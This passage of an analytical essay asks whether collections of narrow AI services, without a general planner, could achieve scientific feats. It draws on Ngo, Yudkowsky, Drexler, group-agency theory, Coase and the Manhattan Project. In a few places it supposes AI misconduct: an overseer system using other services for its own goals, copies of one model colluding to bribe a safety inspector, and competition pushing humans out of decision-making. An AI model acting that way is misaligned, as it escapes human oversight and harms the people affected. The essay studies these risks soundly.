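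Ngo and Yudkowsky then compared a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ngo thought that GPT-3 might already talk more sensibly about abstract science than such a person. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was better read, but said that its breadth didn't amount to much because it lacked the person's depth. He thought that rearranging sentences about economics was about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic.

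Ngo then asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower, and Yudkowsky answered that it might never get far past its present state. Ngo found this a different and surprising coincidence, because it meant humans were only just intelligent enough to have got this far. Yudkowsky replied that a species will naturally start doing science when it is barely able to. If less intelligence had been enough, less intelligent people would have built the internet and be having the same conversation on it. This removes much of the surprise, but Ngo countered that humans may have been only just able to manage civilization, which started with better spears and plows that anyone could develop by tinkering.

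The comparison with GPT-3 complicates the component claim, which is about narrow and general systems, because Yudkowsky is distinguishing deep thinking from shallow. GPT-3 was broad and, in his view, shallow. Even if a mass of shallow thinking turned out to be enough for science, the systems doing it could still be very broad.

### Two dilemmas about divided services

If science needs every kind of step, Drexler's services face a dilemma. Soares, who had moderated the chat, stated it in a 2022 review of AI safety proposals. He expected that anyone who splits AI into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", which makes the services irrelevant, or end up with enough general intelligence inside one of them to recreate the whole problem of controlling a general AI. This follows almost directly from Yudkowsky's picture, in which some component has to take the deep steps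 and is dangerous for that reason.

Soares's review consists largely of imaginary dialogues. The Drexler he argues with is a character called "Imaginary Eric," who proposes separate services that each help with a fragment of some hard problem. Soares warns that his characters are not the real people and that he has probably misunderstood their proposals in important ways. He also says he is giving his overall view without the full arguments for it.

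The word "irrelevant" should also be read in light of Soares's question, which was whether people with narrow services could end the danger from general AI before somebody built one. Later in the review, he objects that undivided systems will start improving rapidly and end the world before people with divided services can save it. This objection is about timing, so services that halved the time needed to develop a vaccine could still be the kind of achievement the analogy leads us to expect, even if they didn't end the danger in time.

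Ngo's earlier criticism, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is that services become harder to make safe individually as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He doubted that there was a workable middle, or that whatever combined the services could stay narrow. He still expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as lawyers do.

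One of Ngo's reasons is that many complex tasks don't split easily. While writing his criticism of Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which he had formed from conversations and essays. This impression drew on much of his background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide it among several services, or how a single service that had it would pass it on to one that wrote essays.

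Another reason is that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need those faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system. That system would be more useful if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo says it would then be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

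Ngo's objection directly challenges Drexler's point that studying finance hardly makes anyone a better chemist, but both men could be right. Finance and chemistry share few facts, yet a financier and a chemist both need to read a report, spot a contradiction in it and decide what to check next. Separate experts could know different things, as Drexler's argument predicts, and still be built on a common core, as Ngo's predicts. Large language models, which surprised Drexler by doing so many jobs at once, look more like what Ngo predicted.

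Shah also expected one system to win because, as he says in his summary of Drexler's report, end-to-end training tends to beat structured designs in deep learning. This means training one system on a whole task, from raw input to final answer, instead of having engineers split the task into stages and build each separately. He thought end-to-end training had already won in computer vision and language processing, and was winning in robotics. Ngo's explanation is that people don't understand the best ways of organizing thought well enough to design them. He accepts a system with parts as long as training can shape them. He adds that if any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

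The pattern depends on having many examples of the whole task, though. The web has an enormous number of images and translated sentences, but people have developed rather few vaccines and even fewer types of reactor. There is almost no data for training a system end to end on reactor development, so dividing the work may be the only option for a while. Shah himself expected services to arrive before AGI, because structured designs tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. He and Ngo mostly argue that a collection of narrow systems would be outcompeted. Such a collection could cost more than a general agent and still build the reactor, so the component claim could be true without reassuring anyone worried about general AI very much.

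### Limiting roles instead of intelligence

Drexler answered Soares's dilemma after a commenter in an online discussion posted Soares's criticism together with an imitation of Soares written by GPT-3.5. Drexler replied to the criticism as if it came from "GTP-Nate", but the reply is serious, and it is certainly his, since it appears in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum. He says that "there's no assumption that intelligence must be limited".

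Drexler therefore accepts that a service may contain a lot of intelligence, but denies that this makes it dangerous in the way Soares supposes. As in his *Open Agency Model*, he limits only the roles that systems play. In his comments, he describes intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems, rather than a thing, like a mind. He relies on different systems to check one another. Defectors make large human conspiracies difficult, and he thinks conspiracy would be even harder for AI systems that are deliberately varied.

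If this works, it answers Soares but does not defend the component claim, because a model that could doubt the thermometer and learn about coatings would be a role-bound agent rather than a component. Soares's worry then becomes whether assigned roles and mutual checking can contain systems able to do far more than their roles require.

Drexler also denies that "weak" systems are irrelevant. He says that systems with focused capabilities can excel at tasks with limits on time and resources, such as engineering design, strategic planning, and testing in which one team attacks and another defends. Engineering design could perhaps be narrow, but strategic planning is hard to call focused because it has to consider whatever might affect the outcome.

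### Whether humans are general at all

Another reply to the objection is that human specialists aren't general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) claims that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". Its main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is probably the best human player ever, yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. People think Carlsen is good at chess because they compare him with other people. Humans also lack some animals' ability to navigate by echo. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are good at the kinds of task evolution prepared them for, and seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots.

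Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

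That is true, but the objection to the component claim requires only that a general agent have an ordinary human's ability to learn. People can have that ability and still lose at chess and see poorly in the dark. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans have it, writing that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". If "general" is the wrong word for this ability, "adaptable" would do, and the objection would still hold because the metallurgist can learn about coatings and AlphaFold can't.

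Their goal for AI is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as a system's ability to adapt until it exceeds humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, and they recommend world models as a basis for planning. A system that met this standard would be a better general agent than any person. AlphaFold, which they praise as an example of specialization, would score very poorly on their measure.

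Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization is more useful to a defender of narrow systems. They argue that a system asked to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" is unlikely to match a protein specialist at proteins unless it develops specialized parts inside. Training on several tasks at once can worsen performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, most of which are patternless and of no interest to anyone. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. No theorem settles how much structure chemistry and finance share, which is what Ngo and Drexler disagree about.

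They recommend building the strongest specialists available and, where necessary, combining them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". This is sensible advice, but the engineers are general agents outside the collection, and they are doing work that, according to the component claim, no general agent has to do.

### What could count against Yudkowsky

Toward the end of the chat, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 wouldn't begin to produce reasonable, correct science papers. His answer was still mostly no for GPT-5, which he imagined as a larger GPT-3 with more training. He was less confident about what people might do with shallow methods in general over five years. He couldn't absolutely rule out a very shallow but skillful scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

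He added a proviso that makes his view hard to test. His main point was that anyone who managed to train a system to do science had probably trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness", because it had picked up many shallow things that together amounted to something deep. He would therefore take a correct paper from an AI system as a sign that the system was no longer shallow, rather than as a refutation of his view.

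Ngo had run into a similar difficulty earlier, when he asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether its points would be new or borrowed from the internet, and said that borrowed points would show no ability to do science. Ngo replied that new points would be hard to verify, and that he wasn't sure most economics professors had ever made one. Good reviews wouldn't settle the question either, because Yudkowsky thinks many published papers contribute nothing to real science. He found a news story about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals with machine-generated nonsense. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

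Any success can be explained by saying either that the system was deeper than people thought or that the task was shallower. Yudkowsky uses both explanations. He believes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, thought more deeply than the chess computer Deep Blue, and also that Go needed less depth than some people had expected. Both may well be true. But if he could choose freely between them after each success, no result would count against his view, so a fair test needs some sign of depth other than the success itself.

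His own remarks suggest a test. He asked why a system powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would not also notice that the world contains humans, and notice itself. By this reasoning, a deep system should show its depth outside its specialty. If a system produced a new and correct theory in chemistry, but showed no awareness of people and could not learn a simple card game, it would look very much like the shallow scientist he thought unlikely. It would also be good evidence for the component claim. A paper by a large language model would not be, however shallow the model, because a model that can write about chemistry, law and card games is not a narrow system.

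In another possible test, researchers would remove every text about one scientific field from a model's training data, give the model the problems that led people to create the field, and see whether it could reinvent it. Success would be strong evidence that the model had invented concepts instead of repeating them. It would be weaker evidence that narrow systems could do the same, because the model would still have been trained on nearly every other subject.

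AI's recent progress in research mathematics doesn't help much to decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both roughly expected it. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, and Yudkowsky also thought it shallower than science. The most telling experiment would test whether a group of systems like AlphaFold, each trained in one domain, could together produce a new scientific concept. Excluding human help would be hard, because a chemist who chooses the question, or recognizes the one output that matters among a thousand, may have taken the deep step.

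## The objection that institutions plan as agents do

A second objection to the analogy is that a company pursues the whole drug even if no employee understands all of it. A mere collection of narrow systems has nothing that plays this role, even if the systems could do all the laboratory work. The chemist who chooses the question, for example, rarely chooses it alone. She works in a laboratory with a director and a budget, and the laboratory belongs to a company that intends to sell a kidney drug within eight years. She may know almost nothing about clinical trials or tablet presses, but the company has hired people who do, and it will close her project if the early results are poor.

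This objection is to the planning claim, that great achievements don't require any person or body to plan the whole. The planner might be the director, or a few board members who know the drug in outline. It might also be the company itself, which would then be a *group agent*, an organization that has its own goals and beliefs and acts on them consistently.

### When a group counts as an agent

When people say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, it is natural to hear this as shorthand for what its managers intend. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such statements can be literally true. Building on a book he wrote with Philip Pettit, a fellow philosopher, he sets three conditions for being an agent:

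- It has states that represent how things are (its beliefs).
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals).
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The drug company arguably meets them too. Its beliefs are in its accounts, trial results and approved forecasts, its goals are in its budgets and strategy, and it acts through employees who sign contracts and run trials.

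The conditions don't specify what an agent must be made of. List accepts firms, courts with several judges, universities, churches and states as agents if they are organized in the right way. He excludes pedestrians on a street, workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public good. The strikers and villagers may share an aim, but the agents are still the individuals. A university can be an agent even if its professors constantly fight about its direction, as long as outsiders need to treat it as one to explain what it does.

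That last point is also List's main argument. Economists explain firms' behavior by attributing aims to them, and political scientists treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if our best explanations require such agents, we have a provisional reason to think they exist, much like physicists' reason for believing in gravity. A skeptic can reply that economists treat a firm as one player because tracking ten thousand employees is too hard, so the firm's agency may be only a convenient assumption. A case where the group's view differs from its members' views would be a stronger argument.

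### Three judges and two questions

Three judges have to decide whether a builder owes damages to a customer. The builder is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

| | P: valid contract? | Q: broke it? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the builder broke it, and that he is not liable, a combination that none of the judges believes.

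To be consistent, the court can follow its majorities on P and Q and hold the builder liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it can follow the majority on the verdict and reject P or Q, although two judges accept each. Either way, the court's position will conflict with what most of its judges think about P, Q or the verdict.

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses the reverse of this case. An appellant gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge finds the first fault, another finds the second, and the third finds neither. A majority therefore rejects each fault, yet two of the three judges favor a retrial. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. The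 board of the drug company might agree by majority in January that the drug is safe enough, and again by majority in April that a factory could make it cheaply. In June, most members could still oppose a launch, even though the board's own policy requires one given those two findings.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these if it meets three requirements. The rule must work for every consistent set of individual opinions, count all members equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Real institutions manage by dropping a requirement. Some give a chairman the last word, so members no longer count equally. Others let earlier decisions bind later ones, so the outcome in June would no longer depend only on the June vote.

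This result supports both sides. A court of three consistent judges can be inconsistent, so a group of agents is not automatically an agent. According to *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler similarly holds that the proofs linking rational agents to the maximization of a goal needn't apply to a system of several rational agents, which may compete with and criticize one another. But a group that makes its decisions consistent can end up following a plan that most of its members would have rejected. Interviewing all the employees and finding nobody who holds the company's plan therefore doesn't show that the company has no plan.

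Some philosophers object that this makes groups look more independent than they are, because members vote strategically. Suppose the court follows its majorities on P and Q, and Judge B wants to spare the builder. He can vote against P as well, though he believes it. The court will then clear the builder on the ground that there was no contract, which only Judge C believes. Judge B, rather than the court, seems to be in control. This may well be a good objection to group agents, but it gives little support to the planning claim, which says that no person or body needs to plan. A board whose members vote strategically still adopts a budget, which the staff then carry out.

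### Firms, markets and laboratories

Markets also produce results that no participant chose, so the dilemma alone doesn't separate institutions that plan from those that don't. The economist Ronald Coase offered a simple way to separate them in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He observed that a workman moves from one department of a factory to another because someone orders him to, not because prices change, as the economic theory of the time assumed. Some economists objected to central planning on the ground that prices already coordinated the economy, and Coase answered that much the same kind of planning was already common inside firms. He quoted D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation".

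Coase did not think that specialization by itself creates a need for planners. Maurice Dobb had argued that a complex division of labor would collapse into chaos without an integrating force, which the firm supplied. Coase replied that the price mechanism was already such a force. This supports the planning claim, because if specialists can coordinate through prices, their specialization alone doesn't show that anyone must direct them.

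Coase explained firms by the cost of using prices. Buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A buyer who needs work done over a long period also can't say in advance exactly what he will want, so he makes a contract that states only the limits within which the other person will take instructions, and decides the details later. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Coase expected managers to make more mistakes as their firm's work became more varied and widely scattered.

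Science as a whole fits neither side of this distinction neatly. Physicists don't usually change fields because of a price or an order. Polanyi's mutual adjustment among scientists is a third mechanism, with no central plan. Science also seems to fail List's conditions. Its textbooks contain something like shared beliefs, but it has no common goal to determine what it does next and no body that acts for it.

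Coase's description fits a laboratory very well, since the director moves a researcher from one project to another without any change in price. His explanation fits too. Nobody can write a contract in January that lists every experiment a chemist will do by December, because January's results determine February's experiments. Research is an extreme example of the kind of work that Coase expected people to organize by direction. Grants fall in between because they often fix a topic and a budget but leave the details to the researcher. Coase accepted that there was no hard line, and he mentioned weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry who could rent power and floor space and get looms and yarn on credit.

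Science includes both planned institutions and unplanned cooperation, and it matters for the analogy which achievements come from each. General theories owe much to unplanned cooperation. Vaccines, aircraft and reactors come mostly from planned institutions, including very large ones such as the Manhattan Project, whose planners kept its purpose from most of the workers. A reader commenting on AI Impacts points out that nobody yet knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded asset market so that the trading itself designs a thorium reactor. Traders can bet on which of two designs will work better, but somebody has to produce the designs first.

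### Whatever combines the services

Drexler's services have much in common with the market as Coase described it, where no one directs the whole. Ngo's 2019 criticism amounts to a prediction that central direction would emerge among them, as it does in a firm. Suppose developers have built many services, each bounded and good at its job, and for most complex tasks some combination of them would do well. Ngo calls whatever finds that combination an overseer, and argues that it would need a broad understanding of the world because the tasks are new and could concern almost anything. If the overseer also had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them, and their individual limits would no longer offer much protection.

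Ngo adds that developers can train many services on short episodes, where an episode is the stretch of work that training scores. A translation service gets its score when the text is done, so training gives it no reason to take later events into account. Ngo doubts that an overseer could be trained this way, because it would probably need episodes of arbitrary length to carry out and monitor a complicated plan. A system that learns from results years away has a reason to take into account everything that might affect them.

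He expected Drexler to answer that the overseer could also consist of bounded services. The dispute would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one, which nobody could settle in 2019.

Ngo's argument seems stronger on breadth of knowledge than on time horizons. A system can predict the distant future without being rewarded for what happens there. A forecasting service could estimate how a factory will perform in ten years, be scored on its forecasts for past factories, and have no stake in this one. Companies already divide long projects, such as developing a drug, in a similar way. A manager runs one stage for a year, and a committee decides whether to fund the next. Each committee member must look far ahead, but nobody's bonus has to wait for the finished drug. The committee does need enough general knowledge to tell whether a stage that met all its targets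 actually succeeded.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* separately argues that companies may stop needing the people who would supply that judgment. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategic advice of one AI system, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her. Competition would then remove people from the process one by one and merge the narrow systems into a single one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo says that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats under discussion. But this argument is about incentives, and the law could still require a human executive even if she were no longer useful.

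Coase thought inventions such as the telephone usually made firms larger, because managers could direct work from farther away. But he noted in a footnote that firms would shrink if the telephone lowered the cost of using markets even more. By the same reasoning, AI would favor larger islands if it made supervision cheap, and Drexler's ocean if it made matching requests to services cheap and reliable. AI may well do both, so it matters which cost falls more.

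### Patchwork AGI and automated corporations

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis and allowed for both forms. Agents that each fall short of AGI could combine into a group agent, as people do in a corporation, or they could trade with one another, as people do in financial markets, so that abilities appear in the whole system without a common plan.

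The paper's main example, the financial report, is of the first kind. One agent searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts the revenue figures, and a third writes code to find trends. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, assigns these tasks and combines the results into a summary. The orchestrator's job requires knowledge of what a financial report is for, which figures belong in it and whether the trends make sense. It looks a lot like a small version of Ngo's overseer. The hypothesis also allows for a sudden jump in ability if someone introduces a better orchestrator, which suggests that much of the collective's intelligence could lie in the orchestrator.

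Tomašev and colleagues think that general intelligence might also emerge without a central orchestrator. Agents could find one another in public directories, ask for help and buy the skills they lack. They say only that this is "not inconceivable", and they give no worked example. This would be the most interesting version for the planning claim, because it would have no central planner, but it would also be the hardest to detect. They suggest looking for tasks that the network regularly solves but no single member can, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

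The hypothesized collective could also reverse the original analogy, with people filling narrow roles, such as doing a physical job or answering a specialist question, while AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. The paper would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. But this arrangement wouldn't support the component claim, because the specialists would be general agents and the AI agents would do the planning.

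*From AGI to ASI* applies the same idea to agents that already have human-level general intelligence. It describes fully automated corporations as group agents with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. These corporations could be more centralized than human companies. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people, so large companies need layers of managers, but an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee at once. To count as superintelligent in the paper, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

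The two papers share an author, Matija Franklin, and draw on the same work by List and Pettit, so their agreement about group agents adds little evidence. Both argue that AI group agents could form, but neither shows that any have. *From AGI to ASI* also warns that specialization in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the "specialists" are role-bound agents. The collectives' gains often come from working in parallel, which experiments on agent teams can help to test.

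However, List's conditions don't require the members of a group agent to be general agents. One narrow system could maintain a forecast of the world, another could score possible plans against a target, and others could carry out the highest-scoring plan. If this worked, the component claim would be true, because every part would be narrow. But the collection would model the world and use that model to plan, which is what nobody needs to build, according to step 5 of the argument. It would then make a real difference whether "any one system" refers to the parts or to the collection, and the collection is what matters for safety.

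### How well corporations plan

Yudkowsky has a rather low opinion of corporations as planners. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, his entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, he asks which tasks they do better than a person. He accepts that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. He then imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much above that player's level, so it would lose to the world champion. In a 1999 chess match, Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of players who voted on their moves over the internet.

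Simple statistics show why adding people to a team helps so little in Go. Suppose everyone on the team proposes a move, the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve, and the team always picks the best one. With 10 people, the best proposal is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 people it is 2.5 above, and with 1,000 it is 3.2, so the last 900 people add less than the 90 before them. Even this is too optimistic, because people with similar training make similar mistakes, and a team of weaker players may not recognize the best move. Designing an aircraft is different because one group can design the landing gear while another designs the galley, and the plane uses both designs.

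In most of the studies that AI Impacts collected, groups did better than individuals of similar average ability. These results don't necessarily contradict Yudkowsky, who compares groups with their best member. Some of the details support him. In a 1952 study of a guessing game like twenty questions, groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A 1938 study found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but worse at making them. Making a crossword is hard to divide among members because each word restricts the others.

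Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. He says corporations are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee" and often seem dumber than their chief executives. He also denies that they consistently maximize anything. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal liability, and employees won't do literally anything to keep the company alive. List, by contrast, suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. The two views are mostly compatible. List's conditions require an agent to have goals and act on them, but not to do so well, so a person who keeps failing to quit smoking is still an agent.

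More importantly for the analogy, Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that corporations have general intelligence and can plan across domains, but "in virtue of being composed of humans". On that view, a corporation can plan because its members can, so replacing them with narrow systems would remove that ability unless someone also built a planner.

### How much planning is enough

A weak planner can still be indispensable. Boeing delivered the first 787 more than three years late, but its partners probably could not have produced wings and a fuselage for the same aircraft if nobody had set the main features and made the parts fit. To do this, Boeing had to keep roughly the same aim for several years and notice when the parts weren't fitting together. It didn't have to maximize anything consistently or be cleverer than its best engineer.

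A defender of the planning claim can point out that having a planner doesn't prove that one is needed. Standards can sometimes take a planner's place. A person can build a computer from parts whose makers never spoke to one another, because the plugs and voltages follow published rules. The people who wrote those rules planned the connections and left the computers to others. This is a good reply for products whose parts have an established arrangement, but it is much weaker for the first reactor of a new type, where nobody yet knows what the parts are or what has to pass between them.

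The planning claim therefore looks false for new aircraft and reactors, and probably for most vaccines, even if the planners were mediocre. It is much more plausible for science as a whole and for the trade that supplies a pencil factory. But this weakens the analogy less than its critics might hope, because if mediocre planning is enough, a human board could supply it to a collection of narrow systems, roughly as Drexler proposes.

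However, groups of AI systems may not share corporations' weakness as planners. Corporations plan poorly partly because their members are people with their own interests, who quarrel, leave, talk to journalists and worry about prison. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that AI agents may be copies of a single model, which would reduce conflict within the group. Copies would make the same mistakes, so a company of them might be no better at Go than one of its members. But it could pursue a sales target more consistently than any human company has, and its members might all go along with a plan to bribe a safety inspector.

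## How specialists worked when the purpose was kept from them

During the Second World War, the US Army's Manhattan Project gave each worker one small part of a job and refused to tell most of them what the job was. The plants that made the material for the first atomic bombs employed about 125,000 people, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). The project is the closest historical test of the component claim, because the Army couldn't remove its workers' general intelligence but could withhold much of the information they would have applied it to. Perhaps a narrow system could do the jobs that people did well without the wider picture, while the jobs that went badly needed something from outside the worker's part.

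A machine operator who has never heard of uranium can still learn a new job, notice smoke and ask for help, so her success is weak evidence that a narrow AI system without those abilities would succeed. A worker's failure is ambiguous evidence too, because the worker may only have lacked a fact that engineers could have built into a narrow system.

### Groves's rule and its exception

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wrote in his memoir that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025). Under this policy, called compartmentalization, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone else. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between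 sites without Groves's permission. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* says that Groves feared an enemy could piece together stray phrases and place names, so every worker had to sign a pledge of silence.

Scientists rebelled against this secrecy. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where they designed the bombs, insisted that difficult problems required weekly meetings and free discussion. He got them, but only inside the laboratory's fence and mainly for senior scientists. A story in the physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* suggests why Oppenheimer wanted them. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman, then a graduate student, visited each research group in Chicago to learn what it was working on. He asked one man why he didn't do a problem another way, and the man solved it in half an hour after his group had spent three months on it.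 The story flatters Feynman, which is a reason for some caution, but an outsider's question can certainly have this effect.

A few people had the overall picture. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer, ran the uranium and plutonium plants. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he says that he and Groves met about once a week, usually wherever there was trouble, and sat down with the right people until they reached a decision. Nichols had no background in nuclear physics, and he told Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, that Compton would have to educate him if he wanted his support.

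Nichols also gives an example of why someone needed to see the overall picture. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb went through three plants that worked on different principles. A thermal diffusion plant enriched it slightly and fed a gaseous diffusion plant, which fed an electromagnetic one. Nichols told the Nuclear Museum's interviewer that the electromagnetic plant could not have produced enough alone. A worker who didn't know what her own plant made could not have suggested connecting it to the other two.

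### The calutron operators

The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, called Y-12, separated uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. It used 1,152 machines called calutrons, each with a vacuum chamber between two large magnets, according to the National Archives' *The Calutron Girls*. The magnets bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds landed in different places. Operators sat at panels and adjusted dials to keep the process steady.

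Nichols had worried that this would take hundreds or even thousands of PhDs. Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran the plant, instead hired young women, many of them straight out of high school. The National Park Service says there were 10,000 of them. One operator recalls in the Tennessee Encyclopedia that she knew only that they were "doing something to help win the war". Nichols says that managers used several cover stories, including one about a gasoline additive that would let bombers fly farther. Some women remembered coworkers who suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often after asking too many questions.

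The physicist Ernest Lawrence, who led the development of the process, had his own team at the plant. In Nichols's account, as ANS Nuclear Cafe quotes it, he told Lawrence that the women were outproducing the PhDs. Lawrence didn't believe him, but they checked and it was true. Lawrence said his men weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women won again. Nichols thought this was because the women were "trained like soldiers", whereas the scientists couldn't resist investigating every minor fluctuation of the dials. The Department of Energy (2018) gives the same explanation, adding that the women alerted a supervisor when something went wrong.

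None of these accounts gives an output figure or says how many machines each side ran. They also disagree about who proposed the contest; the National Archives credits Lawrence. They may all originate with Nichols, who was pleased with the result's effect on morale. The women probably won, but the margin is unknown.

The timing of the comparison also favored the operators. Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had worked out how to operate it, then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman, which trained the women. By then, the right way to set the dials was known. Investigating a small fluctuation wastes time in a race, but it is also how people discover design faults in a machine.

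The operators knew neither the purpose of their work nor the theory behind it. They still used some general abilities to learn an unfamiliar job, recognize a strange reading and explain it to a supervisor. But their daily work was close to what a control program with an alarm can do. A narrow system could plausibly have replaced most of them if someone who understood calutrons answered the alarm.

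When the plant as a whole was in trouble, it needed more than steady operators. Nichols recalls a time when nothing was "coming out of the spout". Tennessee Eastman's top man said that his company was on the right path and should be left to continue. Charles Thomas, whom Groves and Nichols had asked for an outside opinion, disagreed. To settle the disagreement, Groves and Nichols brought in James Conant and Richard Tolman, scientists who advised on the whole project, and both sided with Thomas. Even a company that knew the plant well could be wrong about it, so the people who understood the whole project needed ways to check the company's judgment.

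### Feynman's computing group

Los Alamos also had to calculate what would happen when explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium. The equations were too hard to solve exactly, so the laboratory used IBM machines, built for business accounting, to work through the implosion in small steps. Operators carried a deck of punched cards from machine to machine. One machine multiplied the numbers on the cards, another added them and others sorted the deck. Each deck described the implosion at one moment, and one pass through the machines produced the deck for the next moment.

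Before the machines arrived, the laboratory tested the procedure using women with desk calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added, and a third only cubed the number on each card and passed it on. Feynman says this was far faster than having each person do every step, and matched the speed predicted for the IBM machines. Archer (2021) reports in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* that in a later race against the real machines, the human team kept up for a couple of days and then tired.

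This episode is better evidence for the component claim than the calutron contest, because narrow machines took over the work. Cubing numbers doesn't require general intelligence. But people who understood the equations had broken them down into operations, and human operators still moved the cards. A separate group of human computers also worked at the laboratory throughout the war. One of them told the Nuclear Museum that she knew the work might end the war quickly, knew little else and asked no questions. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, thinks that most histories neglect these women because the first and most-cited accounts came from people who were mainly interested in machines.

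Feynman took over the IBM group in January 1945. Stanley Frankel, who had set it up with Eldred Nelson, had got so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had one printing tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. According to Feynman, though, the real trouble was that nobody had told the operators anything, so the numbers they punched meant nothing to them. Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff, and Feynman gave the operators a lecture on what the calculations were for. They were excited, worked nights without supervision and invented better methods. Feynman says they had done three problems in nine months and then did nine in three months, which is nine times as fast.

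Archer's figures roughly agree. The group had completed less than one simulation a month, then completed 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. So the speedup was real, but it is less clear how much came from the lecture.

Several other things had changed:

- IBM had delivered better multipliers, which the group started using in November 1944. They could multiply three numbers at once, and two of them could also divide.
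- Feynman had replaced Frankel, whose supervision had lapsed.
- The mathematician Richard Hamming arrived in April 1945 to help with the programming.
- The group had learned to run up to three problems at a time, using cards of a different color for each, so that fewer machines stood idle. Archer calls this a major part of the speedup.

Running three problems at once can explain at most a threefold gain, which leaves another threefold gain unexplained. The Los Alamos National Laboratory says that one calculation took three months at first and under three weeks later, so each problem also took much less time. It credits this speedup to Feynman's refinement of the process and doesn't mention the lecture as a cause.

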